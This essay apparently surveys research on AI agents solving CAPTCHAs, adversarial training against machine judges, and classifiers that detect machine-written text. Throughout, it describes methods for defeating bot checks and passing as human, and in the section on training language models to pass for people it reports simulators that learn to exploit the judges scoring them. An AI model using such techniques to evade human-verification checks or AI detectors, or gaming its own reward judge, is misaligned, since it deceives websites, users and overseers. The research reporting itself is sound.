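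Song and colleagues also read failed attempts and sorted them by the step that went wrong. The weaker models failed at perception, misreading distorted text or mistaking one category of object for another. Mid-range models often identified the right target but then clicked beside it or dragged too far. The strongest models mostly failed when they had to keep track of several actions, such as when selecting icons in order or restoring a picture. Some agents submitted too early, or recognised that an attempt had failed and repeated it anyway. On cluttered pages, agents also acted on the wrong part of the page, or clicked where the target would have been in the plain layout.

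This sorting is useful to a developer, but Song and colleagues only give an example of each type of failure and don't count how often it occurred. The scores for separate families help fill this gap. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.5% on clicking objects in photographs in the right order, but only 55.5% on clicking icons in the right order. Both tasks require the model to remember a sequence, so memory for order can't be its main difficulty with the icons. It more likely has trouble telling the icons apart or clicking them accurately.

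### Right answers that the page rejects

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest single drop in the table, losing 64 points and falling from first place to third when the page checked the agent's actions. Its score on restoring scrambled pictures fell from 96.5% to zero, while GPT-5.4's rose from 36.5% to 50.25% on the same type of puzzle. Opus's drop looks more like a consistent mismatch between how it makes its moves and what the check accepts than a loss of ability.

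Song and colleagues conclude that agents aren't ready to stand in for people on protected pages. That is true if standing in for a person means passing the page's checks. But their score combines two kinds of check. Some test whether the agent's moves were legal and whether it actually did the work its answer depends on. An agent that fails these has a fault that could also matter in other tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet. Other checks test whether the actions look automated, and an agent can fail those while doing exactly what its user wanted. A website can refuse an agent for either failure, so the combined score is a good pass/fail measure, but a developer would need the two kinds of rejection reported separately.

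### Missed details

*CaptchaMind* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at perception. Its benchmark, CaptchaBench, has 16,000 training puzzles in eight categories and another 1,600 for testing. A program generated all of them, so the researchers knew the exact position of every object. The puzzles also look realistic. When 50 volunteers tried to tell them from screenshots of real CAPTCHAs, they were right 51% of the time.

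The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 47.4% of the CAPTCHAs. Wang and colleagues attribute most failures to the models judging a picture by its overall impression. In one example, GPT-5 had to add up eight dice. It read a six as a four, overlooked one of two dice stacked close together, and answered 20 when the total was 25.

The researchers tested this diagnosis by training a small model, CaptchaMind, to draw boxes around the relevant parts of a picture before acting. It solved 16% of the puzzles in which it found fewer than a fifth of those regions, and about 91% of those in which it found more than 60%. This is only a correlation, and puzzles whose objects are hard to find may be hard for other reasons too.

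A second experiment is more convincing. During training, the researchers rewarded the model for marking the right regions on the two tasks it had found hardest. Without this reward, success fell from 71% to 56% on matching connected icons and from 71% to 54.5% on selecting pictures, while the average over the other six tasks stayed at about 87%. Attention to the right regions was therefore a cause of success on those two tasks. With the reward, CaptchaMind averaged 82.9% over all eight tasks.

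### Answers never submitted

A low score can also have a much simpler cause than poor vision. CaptchaArena, released in September 2026, contains 50,000 puzzles of the same 20 types as Open CaptchaWorld. Every system works from screenshots alone and must give the exact position of each click. Two people who attempted the 4,000 test puzzles under the same conditions got 94.1% right, while Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, got 11.4%.

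The model averaged 56.6% on the four types where the page submits the answer automatically. On the other 16, it had to press a submit button and never scored above 0.5%, because it worked on the page but almost never submitted an answer. Two larger versions of the model did the same and scored no better. Zhang and colleagues call this failure procedural rather than perceptual, but with so few answers submitted, the scores on those 16 types are not evidence about the model's perception. After the researchers trained the model on worked solutions, it submitted 96.8% of the time and solved 70.5% of the puzzles.

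Zhang and colleagues then let the trained model try each puzzle five times, which helps to separate things it can't do from things it does unreliably. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in five = 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

The model solved the sliding puzzle 42.2% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 93.5% success over five attempts, close to the 91.0% the model achieved. Its failures therefore look random, and it can solve nearly all of these puzzles. When asked to choose photographs that show something, such as a crossing, it succeeded 56.8% of the time. The formula predicts 98.5% over five attempts, but the model reached only 79.0%, so it kept failing on the same puzzles. People solved only 65.5% of these puzzles, which suggests that some of the official answers are debatable. More practice at dragging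 might fix the sliding failures, but no training will make an agent reliably agree with debatable answers.

### Which difficulties last

*CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that makes a language model write a list of the objects in a puzzle and their positions before it acts. On Open CaptchaWorld, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 25.0% to 46.8%, with similar gains for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models were unchanged, so their low scores in 2025 were partly due to how the agents used them.

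Sun and colleagues identify three lasting difficulties from the remaining failures: exact counting, continuous geometry (judging an angle or a distance precisely) and carrying out steps in a fixed order. They suggest that CAPTCHA designers could build on these. But they tested no model newer than 2025, and some of the difficulty may come from their method, because a written list of objects is a poor way to record an exact angle. CaptchaArena's scores for individual puzzle types include newer models and can be used to check these findings.

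| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up dice | 9.0% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 83.0% |
| Sliding a piece into its hole | 13.5% | 40.0% | 16.5% | 99.5% |
| Clicking the end of a path | 88.5% | 63.0% | 15.5% | 100% |
| Clicking symbols in order | 81.5% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Selecting every square an object covers | 9.0% | 12.5% | 12.0% | 73.5% |

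Counting is still difficult for AI agents, at least when they have to total many items. Each dice puzzle can show up to six pictures with several dice in each, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. An agent that read each die correctly 95% of the time would get a total of 20 dice right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 94.5% on a task that involves adding the numbers hit by a few darts.

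The evidence on geometry is mixed. GPT-5.4 can find the end of a path but can't align a slider, although Claude Opus 4.6 aligned 98% of the sliders in HLL's normal setting. The claim about order looks like the weakest of the three, since GPT-5.4 clicked symbols in order 81.5% of the time and the trained 9B model did so more than 90% of the time. All the models did badly at selecting every square that an object covers, which people also find fairly hard. Sun and colleagues' list of three doesn't include this task.

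The same model's score can also vary widely between benchmarks. GPT-5.4 scored 70.0% on HLL's clean pages and 49.4% on CaptchaArena. A single percentage for CAPTCHA solving is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which puzzles were tested.

### The newest models

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models had largely solved the older CAPTCHA benchmarks by November 2026. It introduces a harder test of 125 tasks that require understanding three-dimensional space, such as moving a sofa round the corner of a corridor. The agent clicks and drags, sees the result and can correct itself, with no time limit. People solved 94.1% of the tasks, compared with 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 65.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 57.9% for Gemini 4 Argon and 32.0% for Kimi K3, the best open model.

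Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the programs that generate the CAPTCHAs but failed to solve about a third of the puzzles. The servers that set the first CAPTCHAs couldn't reliably solve their own puzzles either.

GPT-6 Astra's highest score was 85.3%, on tasks that required predicting how an object would look after a change and tasks that required moving objects and correcting each move by its visible result. Its lowest was 52.0%, on tasks that required tracking moving objects and people across frames. Ding and colleagues found that most failures of the strongest models came from misreading the screenshot, even when it showed the outcome of the model's own last action. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Open models rarely corrected wrong early conclusions and often cited nonexistent visual evidence to support them.

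Misreading the result of an action is a more serious fault than aiming a drag badly. An agent that misses a button can see that nothing happened and try again, but one that misreads the result has no reason to. It could also misread the result of sending a payment.

### Does the training help outside CAPTCHAs?

The win-win argument was based on the assumption that a program able to solve CAPTCHAs would be useful elsewhere. Researchers can now test this by training an agent on the puzzles it fails and then giving it other work, but most haven't. Wang and colleagues tested CaptchaMind only on other CAPTCHAs, where it scored 71.0% on 100 screenshots from live websites. Zhang and colleagues reported gains from further training on two outside collections, both of CAPTCHAs. Sun and colleagues trained no model and also tested their system only on CAPTCHAs.

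*CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on ordinary screen work. A native GUI agent is a single model that turns screenshots into clicks and typing, with no separate software to interpret the page. The researchers trained four versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, two with 8 billion parameters and two with 32 billion, and called them ReCAP. The training data included examples in which the model failed a puzzle and a stronger model explained and corrected the mistake. In one 8B version, adding these examples raised the success rate on new CAPTCHAs of the same kinds from 62.9% to 71.9%.

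They then ran the models on general tests of operating phones, websites and desktop programs. The table compares the best CAPTCHA solver, a 32B version, with the 8B version whose scores fell the most.

| Test | 32B, before → after | 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phone tasks, step-by-step instructions | 67.0 → 67.4 | 65.8 → 58.6 |
| Phone tasks, overall goal only | 49.8 → 50.2 | 49.0 → 43.8 |
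| Finding the right item on a screen | 92.8 → 91.9 | 92.1 → 80.0 |
| Website tasks | 47.1 → 49.6 | 42.6 → 38.4 |
| Locating parts of a desktop program's layout | 48.4 → 55.7 | 33.1 → 30.5 |

The 32B model's success rate on CAPTCHAs more than doubled, from 39.3% to 84.2%, while its general skills barely changed except for a gain in reading layouts. The 8B model got worse at everything in the table. Chen and colleagues suggest that a smaller model has less capacity to learn the puzzles without weakening the skills it already had.

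Even the gain in layout may not come from CAPTCHAs. About 73,000 of the roughly 230,000 training examples were ordinary screen tasks, which the researchers added to preserve the model's general skills. Showing that the CAPTCHAs caused the gain would require comparing ReCAP with a model trained on the ordinary tasks alone. The result is good evidence that a large enough model can learn to solve CAPTCHAs without losing much of its other abilities, but only weak evidence that this training makes it a better agent.

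ReCAP's 32B model solved 84.2% of puzzles like those it had trained on, which involved tasks such as recognising icons and dragging sliders. It solved only 1.6% of TuringSpace, where a model has to work out what another person in a scene can see. Its training evidently didn't teach it to do this.

Ding and colleagues have the strongest evidence that training on CAPTCHA puzzles transfers to other tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 55,000 worked solutions to their spatial puzzles, which raised its score from 1.6% to 33.1% on new puzzles from the same generators. The model also improved on all seven outside benchmarks they tried, which covered other CAPTCHAs, spatial understanding and pointing tasks for robots. It gained 9.9 points on questions about videos of real rooms, although it had trained only on generated puzzles. None of the seven benchmarks covers everyday computer work such as filling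 in a form or editing a document, so it is still unknown whether the training would improve an office assistant.

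## Turing Learning: training a system against a machine judge

To fix the faults that CAPTCHAs exposed in AI agents, researchers had to work out what was going wrong and prepare training examples for it. Turing Learning instead uses a machine judge's verdicts as the training signal, so a system gets better at passing for whatever it imitates without anyone having to identify its faults. Li, Gauci and Groß (2016) used the method in *Turing learning* to work out the rules that robots in a swarm were following.

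### Recovering a swarm's hidden rules

Li and colleagues first simulated e-pucks, two-wheeled robots about 7 cm across. Each robot has a sensor that detects only whether another robot is straight ahead. Four wheel speeds determine its behaviour. On a scale from −1 (full speed backwards) to 1 (full speed forwards), its left and right wheels turn at −0.7 and −1.0 when no robot is ahead, and at 1.0 and −1.0 when one is. The robot therefore reverses in a circle until another comes into view, then spins on the spot. Following these rules, the robots gather into a single cluster.

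The task is to recover the four numbers by watching the robots move, without knowing what their sensors report. It works like this:

1. A computer creates 100 models, each a guess at the four numbers, and 100 judges, each a small neural network with 46 adjustable parameters.
2. For each model, one simulated robot follows the model's rules among ten robots that follow the real ones. The computer records every robot's forward speed and turning speed ten times a second for ten seconds.
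3. Every judge labels each recording as genuine or counterfeit.
4. A model's score is the share of judges it fooled. A judge's score is the average of two shares: the genuine recordings it accepted and the counterfeit ones it rejected.
5. The computer keeps the 50 best models and the 50 best judges, fills the empty places with randomly altered versions of them, and starts again.

After 1,000 rounds, the best models' errors in the four speeds averaged 0.01, 0.01, 0.07 and 0.06 over 30 runs. The two speeds used when a robot saw nothing settled after about 50 rounds and the other two after about 200, probably because the robots saw nothing 91.2% of the time. Small errors in one robot's rules can change what a whole swarm does, so Li and colleagues also had 50 simulated robots follow each recovered model. With all 30 models, the robots gathered about as tightly as they did under the real rules.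 The method also worked on a different behaviour, pushing objects together, and on most of 1,000 sets of rules chosen at random.

In the physical experiment, eight e-pucks followed the original rules and two tested the models, while an overhead camera tracked all ten. Each of the ten runs took five hours, excluding time spent changing batteries and freeing stuck robots. The median recovered speeds were −0.65, −0.99, 0.99 and −0.99, and 40 real robots using them gathered much as they did with the original speeds.

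This is strong evidence that the method works on a small problem. In most of the experiments, including the physical one, Li and colleagues specified the form of the rules in advance, so the computer only had to find the numbers. When they used a general neural network as the model, it still recovered the behaviour reasonably well, but larger networks did worse.

### Why a fixed error measure failed

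Engineers usually fit a model by choosing a measure of error and minimizing it. Li and colleagues also tried this, using the sum of squared differences between the model's speeds and the real robots' speeds at each moment. This method recovered the wrong rules, estimating the left wheel's speed at about −0.54 whether or not the robot saw another robot, when the true speeds in the two cases were −0.7 and 1.0.

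They proved that this measure could not have found the right rules. Write Y for a real robot's left-wheel speed at some moment and X for the model's. The two robots see different things at that moment, so X and Y are independent, and

average of (X − Y)² = Var(X) + Var(Y) + (mean of X − mean of Y)²,

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a speed varies. A model with exactly the right rules has the same mean and variance as the real robot, so its error is 2 Var(Y). A model that always drives at the average speed has no variance, so its error is only Var(Y), half as large. The average speed is 0.912 × (−0.7) + 0.088 × 1.0, or −0.55, which is almost exactly what the computer found. A robot that ignores its sensor therefore gets a better score than a perfect copy.

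The judges receive whole recordings, so they can detect that a robot never switches from circling to spinning. A different fixed measure, such as one that compared how often each speed occurred, might also have detected this, but Li and colleagues didn't test one. The advantage of learned judges is that nobody has to think of the right measure in advance.

### Using the judges to find faulty robots

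Li and colleagues suggest that, once the rules are known, the judges could be used to detect robots that behave abnormally, without anyone having to define "abnormal" beforehand. They tested the judges on 14,641 models spread evenly over the possible rules. To limit false alarms, they counted a robot as abnormal only if a judge rejected it in all ten trials.

The judge with the best training score was right only 62–80% of the time for most of the training. By the later rounds nearly all the models resembled the real robots, so the judges that scored best were good at spotting small differences but could miss larger ones. Another judge in the population was always much more accurate, and the most accurate reached over 95%.

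But Li and colleagues identified that judge by testing all of them on the 14,641 models. An engineer would also need a collection of abnormal robots to choose the right judge, which removes much of the method's appeal. The 95% is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same models to choose the judge and to test it. All the abnormal robots in these tests followed the wrong rules, and none had a mechanical fault such as a jammed wheel.

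### Adversarial networks and the judge's slope

In the swarm experiments, the computer learned only each model's score and then tried random changes. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, independently invented a similar contest that extracts much more from each verdict. One neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into outputs such as pictures of faces. A second, the discriminator, acts as the judge. For each picture x it gives D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. The two networks pull the following quantity in opposite directions:

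V = average of log D(x) over real pictures + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated pictures.

The judge is trained to increase V by giving high probabilities to real pictures and low ones to generated pictures, while the generator is trained to reduce V by producing pictures to which the judge gives high probabilities.

Suppose the generator stays fixed for a while. Write p(x) for how common x is among real pictures and q(x) for how common it is among generated ones. For each x, the judge does best by choosing the D that maximises p log D + q log(1 − D). The slope of this expression, p/D − q/(1 − D), is zero when

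D(x) = p(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x)).

The judge should give 0.75 to a picture that is three times as common among real pictures as among generated ones. Calling every picture that scores above 0.5 real gives the highest accuracy the earlier formula allows. If the generator reproduces the real pictures perfectly, p equals q everywhere and the best judge always answers 0.5.

The generator learns from the slope of D. Suppose the real items are single numbers that follow a bell curve centred on 5, and the generator's numbers follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best judge's output is then 0.12 at 3, 0.5 at 4 and 0.88 at 5. Since the output rises with the number, the generator should make its numbers larger. For a picture, D has a slope for every pixel, which shows whether brightening that pixel slightly would raise the judge's output. The training program traces these slopes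 back through the generator to adjust its parameters.

This is the most automatic way to use a judge for diagnosis. The slopes are thousands of small numbers that together indicate what is wrong, and the program uses them to correct the fault without anyone having to notice, for example, that the two eyes don't match.

Early in training, the judge easily recognises the generator's pictures and log(1 − D) is almost flat, so the slope can be too small to be useful. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise log D instead, which has the same ideal solution. In the example with numbers, this makes the slope at 3 about seven times as steep. The generator may also start producing nearly the same output every time if it trains for too long against an unchanged judge. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "the Helvetica scenario" and avoided it by updating the two networks in turn.

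### Judging how a game character moves

A learned judge can also measure a system's progress without being used to train it. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) wanted to know whether computer-controlled characters moved through a video game like human players. Asking people after every round of training would have been too slow and expensive, so they built six automated judges and compared them with human judges.

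The researchers recorded seven people and two programs finding their way to a target on a large three-dimensional map. One program received only positions, distances and angles. The other also received a coarse depth image of the scene, which the researchers expected to make it move more like a person. Sixty employees of the researchers' institution then watched pairs of videos and chose the one more likely to show a human player. They picked the human 84% of the time against the program with the depth image and 77% of the time against the other program. Yet when they compared the two programs directly, they usually judged the one with the depth image more human.

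The automated judges had learned from other recordings, labelled only as human or program. The table shows how often these judges agreed with the majority of people. For pairs with a real human, the majority was always right, so the first column of figures also gives the judges' accuracy.

| What the judge received | Human against program | Program against program |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, one at a time | 85.0% | 47.5% |
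| Positions in sequence | 85.0% | 40.0% |
| Video frames in sequence | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| The video compressed into one striped image | 71.7% | 47.5% |
| Video frames, one at a time | 63.3% | 22.5% |
| The route drawn on a map | 58.3% | 52.5% |

The judges given video had the same information as the people but did worse than those given only positions. Devlin and colleagues think the video judges had memorised details of the training videos, since they did well on recordings of the players they had trained on. None of the six judges could reliably predict which of two programs people would find more human. The figures are rough because there were only 12 pairs of the first kind and 8 of the second.

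The second failure matters more to a developer, because nearly every comparison during training is between two versions of a program. If the judge can't rank them, the developer can't use it to tell whether the new version is an improvement. Devlin and colleagues also advised against using their judges as a training reward, because a program can learn to exploit a judge that never changes.

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) later built a game-playing program that human judges couldn't distinguish from a person. They also analysed the reasons judges gave for their choices, which provides an explicit list of faults that an automated score doesn't.

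### Training language models to pass for people

The judge's gradient is hard to use on text because a word, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't be changed by a small amount. Researchers mostly use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several replies, the judge scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to imitate particular people from their earlier messages. A much larger language model acted as judge. It read a person's real reply beside the generated one and gave a score s from 1 to 7, where 1 means that the real reply looks more human and 7 that the generated one does. The reward was

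(min(s, 5) − 1) ÷ 6,

so any score above 5 earned no more than a 5. The researchers added this limit because the model had learned to get scores that made it look much more human than the actual humans.

Next, 360 people chose between real and generated replies. They picked the trained model's reply 57% of the time for chats with AI assistants and 50% of the time for Reddit discussions. The version from before reinforcement learning, trained only to copy human messages, scored 49% and 41%.

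The Reddit result is a clear improvement, because replies that people could recognise as the model's became indistinguishable from real ones. The chat result is harder to interpret, because people were already guessing before the reinforcement learning, at 49%, and the 57% after it is further from chance. The reward may have contributed to this, since a score of 4, the middle of the scale, receives a reward of 0.5 and a score of 5 receives 0.67, so the model is still rewarded for seeming slightly more human than a human. People may also have been poor judges, since another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the real replies at least as well as people did in most of the comparisons.

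The target of such training can also be another machine. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a weaker language model imitates a stronger one, which is also the judge. The weaker model's reward rises with the probability the stronger model assigns to the answer having come from a model of its own type.

### Learning the judge instead of the behaviour

Training can raise the judge's score without making the system any more like what it imitates. The best evidence comes from Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They built UserLM-2.0, a simulated user that receives a task, such as getting help with a piece of writing, and talks with an AI assistant to complete it.

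Their judge is a small language model that reads only the user's messages and estimates whether a real person wrote them. When the researchers included the assistant's replies, the judge could recognise every simulated conversation by the assistant's style, which differed from that in the real conversations.

In early experiments, the judge stayed the same. Within 75 training steps, the simulator was getting the maximum reward by writing much longer messages and having shorter conversations. The researchers then retrained the judge every 25 steps, taking half of its training material from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones.

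The next table compares this method with the alternatives. A conversation "passes" if it fools at least one of three judges not used in training. It is "usable" if it also conveys at least 80% of the task, ends properly and avoids gross errors such as slipping into the assistant's role.

| How the simulator learned to sound natural | Passes | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Copying real users only, no reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 27.8% |
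| Reinforcement learning with no reward for naturalness | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Judge trained once | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Language model rating naturalness from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Language model choosing between real and simulated | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Judge retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |

Rewarding the simulator for fooling a fixed judge made it far less natural than giving it no reward for naturalness. Gul and colleagues read its conversations and found that it had settled on a narrow range of message lengths and numbers of turns that reliably fooled that judge. Prompting a language model to act as the judge was nearly as harmful.

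Retraining solved much of the problem, but the 71.8% overstates the result. Two of the three final judges were classifiers that the researchers trained for the purpose, and the third was Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. The classifier that specialised in the simulator it was judging gave conversations from UserLM-2.0 an average 9.4% probability of being real, compared with 25.3% for the version that had only copied real users. The more general classifier's average also fell, from 50.7% to 36.1%. Only Pangram's score improved, from 50.7% to 59.2%.

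Reinforcement learning made UserLM-2.0 much better at pursuing its task, but also easier for two of the three judges to recognise. The model is also still too wordy, needing a median of 59 words to convey each part of a task, compared with 34 for real users.

Prompted judges harmed Gul's simulators but seem to have helped Wang's. Wang and colleagues limited the reward, penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real ones, and judged single replies rather than whole conversations. Any of these choices could have prevented the worst exploitation. But they didn't train a new classifier on their simulator's replies, the test that exposed UserLM-2.0. They acknowledge that their simulator may have learned to exploit the judge's blind spots, though the results with human judges are some evidence against this.

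As the judge keeps learning, it may forget how to recognise a trick that the system has abandoned, so the system can return to that trick later. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a language model to give answers that are both correct and human-like. To counter forgetting, its judge also trains on a random sample of the model's earlier answers. The judge sees only the model's correct answers, because otherwise it could learn to recognise the machine by its mistakes and teach the model nothing about style.

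### Judges that ask questions

All these judges can use only the data they are given, whereas Turing's interrogator could ask questions. Groß, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Generalizing GANs*, tested how much that matters. They simulated an agent with four internal states, each with its own speed. A high or low signal controlled how the agent moved between states. The agent fell back unless the signal changed as soon as it advanced, so it could reach the later states, and stay there long enough to be observed, only if the signal changed at the right times.

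In one version of the experiment, the judge controlled the signal. In two others, the signal changed at random and the judge only observed. Over 20 runs of each, only the version with the active judge recovered all the agent's rules accurately. A judge that can't trigger a behaviour may rarely see it, so there is little pressure on the model to reproduce it correctly.

Hernández-Orallo proposes a machine questioner that keeps learning, partly because even trained human judges eventually stop improving. He distinguishes the effort of solving a problem from the effort of producing it and the effort of checking the answer. A program can easily check whether a robot has escaped from a maze, but checking the translation of a poem is hard, so researchers usually rely on human judges for such tasks. He expects people to find this checking increasingly difficult as AI systems take on harder work.

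The proposal has two versions. In "Turing testing", a machine judge questions a real entity and an imitator, finds out after each verdict whether it was right, and improves. The imitator may learn too, but the purpose is to build a good judge. "Adversarial testing" removes the entity being imitated. A machine tester looks for the questions that reveal most about one system's abilities. If the system has a probability r of answering a question correctly, the information the tester can expect from the answer is

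−r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) bits.

The tester gains 1 bit of information on average from a question that the system has a 0.5 chance of answering correctly, but only 0.47 bits when that chance is 0.9, so the tester should choose questions that the system gets right about half the time. Hernández-Orallo prefers to leave out the human standard wherever possible. He thinks it absurd to aim for a self-driving car that drives like an average person rather than one that has fewer accidents.

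Other experiments support parts of this proposal. Gul and colleagues showed that a judge has to keep learning if the system it judges is learning from it, and Groß and colleagues showed that questioning a system can reveal things that watching it doesn't. But scores from a changing judge are hard to compare, because systems tested later face a better judge. In adversarial testing, testers could avoid this by reporting the difficulty of the problems a system can solve, but they would need a fixed scale of difficulty, which is easier to construct for mazes than for translated poems.

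## Classifiers that show what gives machine text and speech away

In Turing Learning, a judge's verdicts can correct a system's faults without anyone finding out what they were. Other researchers want to know what the faults are. They train a classifier to tell human output from machine output, then measure how the two differ in features that people can understand, such as word length or tone of voice.

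Social scientists need such a list because they have begun using language models in place of people. A team might simulate a social network to test a new way of ranking posts before real users see it. If the simulated users are much politer than real ones, the team could conclude that the new ranking is harmless when it would start arguments.

### A Turing test in three layers

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine language models reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. All nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Eight had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, had 70 billion. For comparison, they took 20 real replies from each of 250 users on X, 492 users of Reddit's politics forum, and 59 groups of similar accounts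 on Bluesky.

The first layer of the test measures detectability. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model often used for sorting text, on equal numbers of human and machine replies, then measured its accuracy on replies left out of the training data.

The second layer compares the meaning of the machine's reply with that of the user's real reply to the same post. A program turns each reply into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the two lists are a and b, then

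similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|),

which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the replies have nothing to do with each other.

In the third layer, the researchers looked for specific differences between human and machine replies. They used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to sort the replies using only features a person can interpret, such as the number of words, hashtags and emoji, or a toxicity score. They also counted words in 194 categories, including affection and aggression, and checked which categories people and models used at different rates.

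Pagan and colleagues first used a common method, a persona prompt describing the user's interests and style. BERT distinguished human from machine replies with at least 85% accuracy for every model on every platform, so the total variation distance between the two was at least about 0.7. Replies on X were the hardest to detect. Models trained to follow instructions were easier to detect than base models, which have only learned to continue text. The 70B model was no harder to detect than the small ones.

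Median similarity in meaning seems low, ranging from about 0.2 on X to 0.3 on Bluesky. Some of the difference may not be due to machines, since two people can also answer a post about taxes in completely different ways. The study doesn't report how similar two real people's replies to the same post would be.

Toxicity was among the most useful features for detecting nearly every model on all three platforms. Hashtags and emoji also helped identify machine text on X, while the number and length of words mattered more on Bluesky and Reddit. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct stood out for their hashtags and Qwen 2.5 for its emoji, so a fix for one model might do little for another. The word counts showed differences in positive emotion, affection and optimism, and on Reddit also in politics, aggression and power.

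Two of the models that BERT found harder to detect, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, had some of the largest numbers of differences in topic and emotion. A developer who looked only at detectability would have missed this. Some differences, such as a gap in word count, may partly reflect the researchers' instructions, because they asked the models for one-sentence replies and real users had no such limit.

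### Which repairs worked

The researchers then added one repair after another and ran BERT again at each step.

| Repair | Effect on BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Describing the user in a persona prompt | Little change, sometimes a slight rise |
| Adding ten of the user's earlier replies | Fell by 2–6 points |
| Adding relevant posts from the user's history | Fell by a further 2–10 points |
| Fine-tuning the model (training it further) on real replies | Often fell for instruction-trained models, often rose for base models |
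| Generating 20 replies and choosing the most human-looking | Usually fell by a further 5–10 points |

BERT still detected most of the base models' replies with 75–85% accuracy when the models used the best combination of prompts and fine-tuning. Choosing from 20 replies lowered the accuracy further, and Pagan and colleagues report 70–80% overall after optimisation. None of the models came close to 50%.

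The failure of personas is surprising because a persona prompt in UC San Diego's study led people to choose Llama 3.1 405B as the human 56% of the time. But that prompt gave specific directions about how to write, whereas Pagan's personas described each user in general terms. Ten real replies show exactly how someone punctuates, which a description such as "sarcastic and informal" doesn't. The judges also differed, and a trained classifier may ignore much of what a persona changes, since GPTZero's accuracy hardly moved when the San Diego persona fooled people.

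Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) found in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* that fine-tuned replies were harder to detect than prompted ones, whereas Pagan's result on fine-tuning was mixed. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 examples in English and another 5,000 in German, each showing three of a user's earlier replies and a new post to answer. They then trained classifiers to sort replies into human, prompted and fine-tuned, and scored them with F1, which penalises both missed replies and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best classifier setup scored 0.80 in English and 0.83 in German on prompted replies, but 0.64 and 0.69 on fine-tuned ones.

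Fine-tuning made the replies clearly harder to spot. It also made their tone more like people's, since the prompted replies had been too positive. Münker and colleagues tested only one model, which was trained to follow instructions, the kind that fine-tuning tended to help in Pagan's study. A base model may gain less from fine-tuning because it hasn't acquired an assistant's manner.

### Sounding human and meaning the same thing

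Pagan and colleagues say their most important finding is a trade-off between sounding human and keeping the meaning. The prompts and fine-tuning that made replies hardest to detect also lowered their similarity to the real replies, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X.

The researchers chose from the 20 replies in two ways. One used a random forest to find the reply most likely to pass for human, and the other picked the reply closest in meaning to what the user actually wrote.

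| Median similarity in meaning | Persona prompt only | Most human-looking of 20 | Closest in meaning of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Choosing replies by meaning greatly raised similarity but didn't reliably make them harder to detect. Pagan and colleagues conclude that similarity in meaning and avoiding detection are competing goals.

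Their own figures suggest that the two qualities are nearly unrelated rather than in competition. If the goals competed, the two methods should choose the same reply less often than the 5% expected by chance (1 in 20), but they did so about 5–10% of the time. If the qualities are unrelated, about one reply in 16 would be in the top quarter for both (¼ × ¼), so a typical set of 20 would contain one.

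The drop caused by better prompts is stronger evidence of a trade-off, but it is small and has another possible explanation. A bland, on-topic reply may be moderately close to almost anything a person would say, whereas a reply with a definite opinion sounds more human but is far from the real user's reply whenever that user had a different opinion.

Choosing replies by meaning also requires the real reply, which a simulator of future events wouldn't have. The high similarity scores therefore show that the models can produce replies similar to the real ones, but researchers would need another way to identify them.

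### Why people miss what classifiers find

In the same month, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), a team that included Pagan, published a result more favorable to language models. In *The Collective Turing Test*, they showed people a Reddit post with two discussions below it and asked which was real. GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B had written the fake discussion one comment at a time, with instructions to behave like a Reddit user but no persona. The two discussions had the same number of comments and the same pattern of who replied to whom, and their comments were about the same length.

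The 203 participants made 1,205 choices and were right 61% of the time. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama (56%). Longer discussions weren't reliably easier, although people did better with eight comments than with one.

Bouleimen and colleagues point out that participants mistook the machines for people in 39% of cases, above the 30% "traditionally associated with passing the Turing Test". That threshold comes from a prediction by Turing, which he didn't propose as a pass mark. Participants who were guessing would have made this mistake 50% of the time, so these participants could detect some difference.

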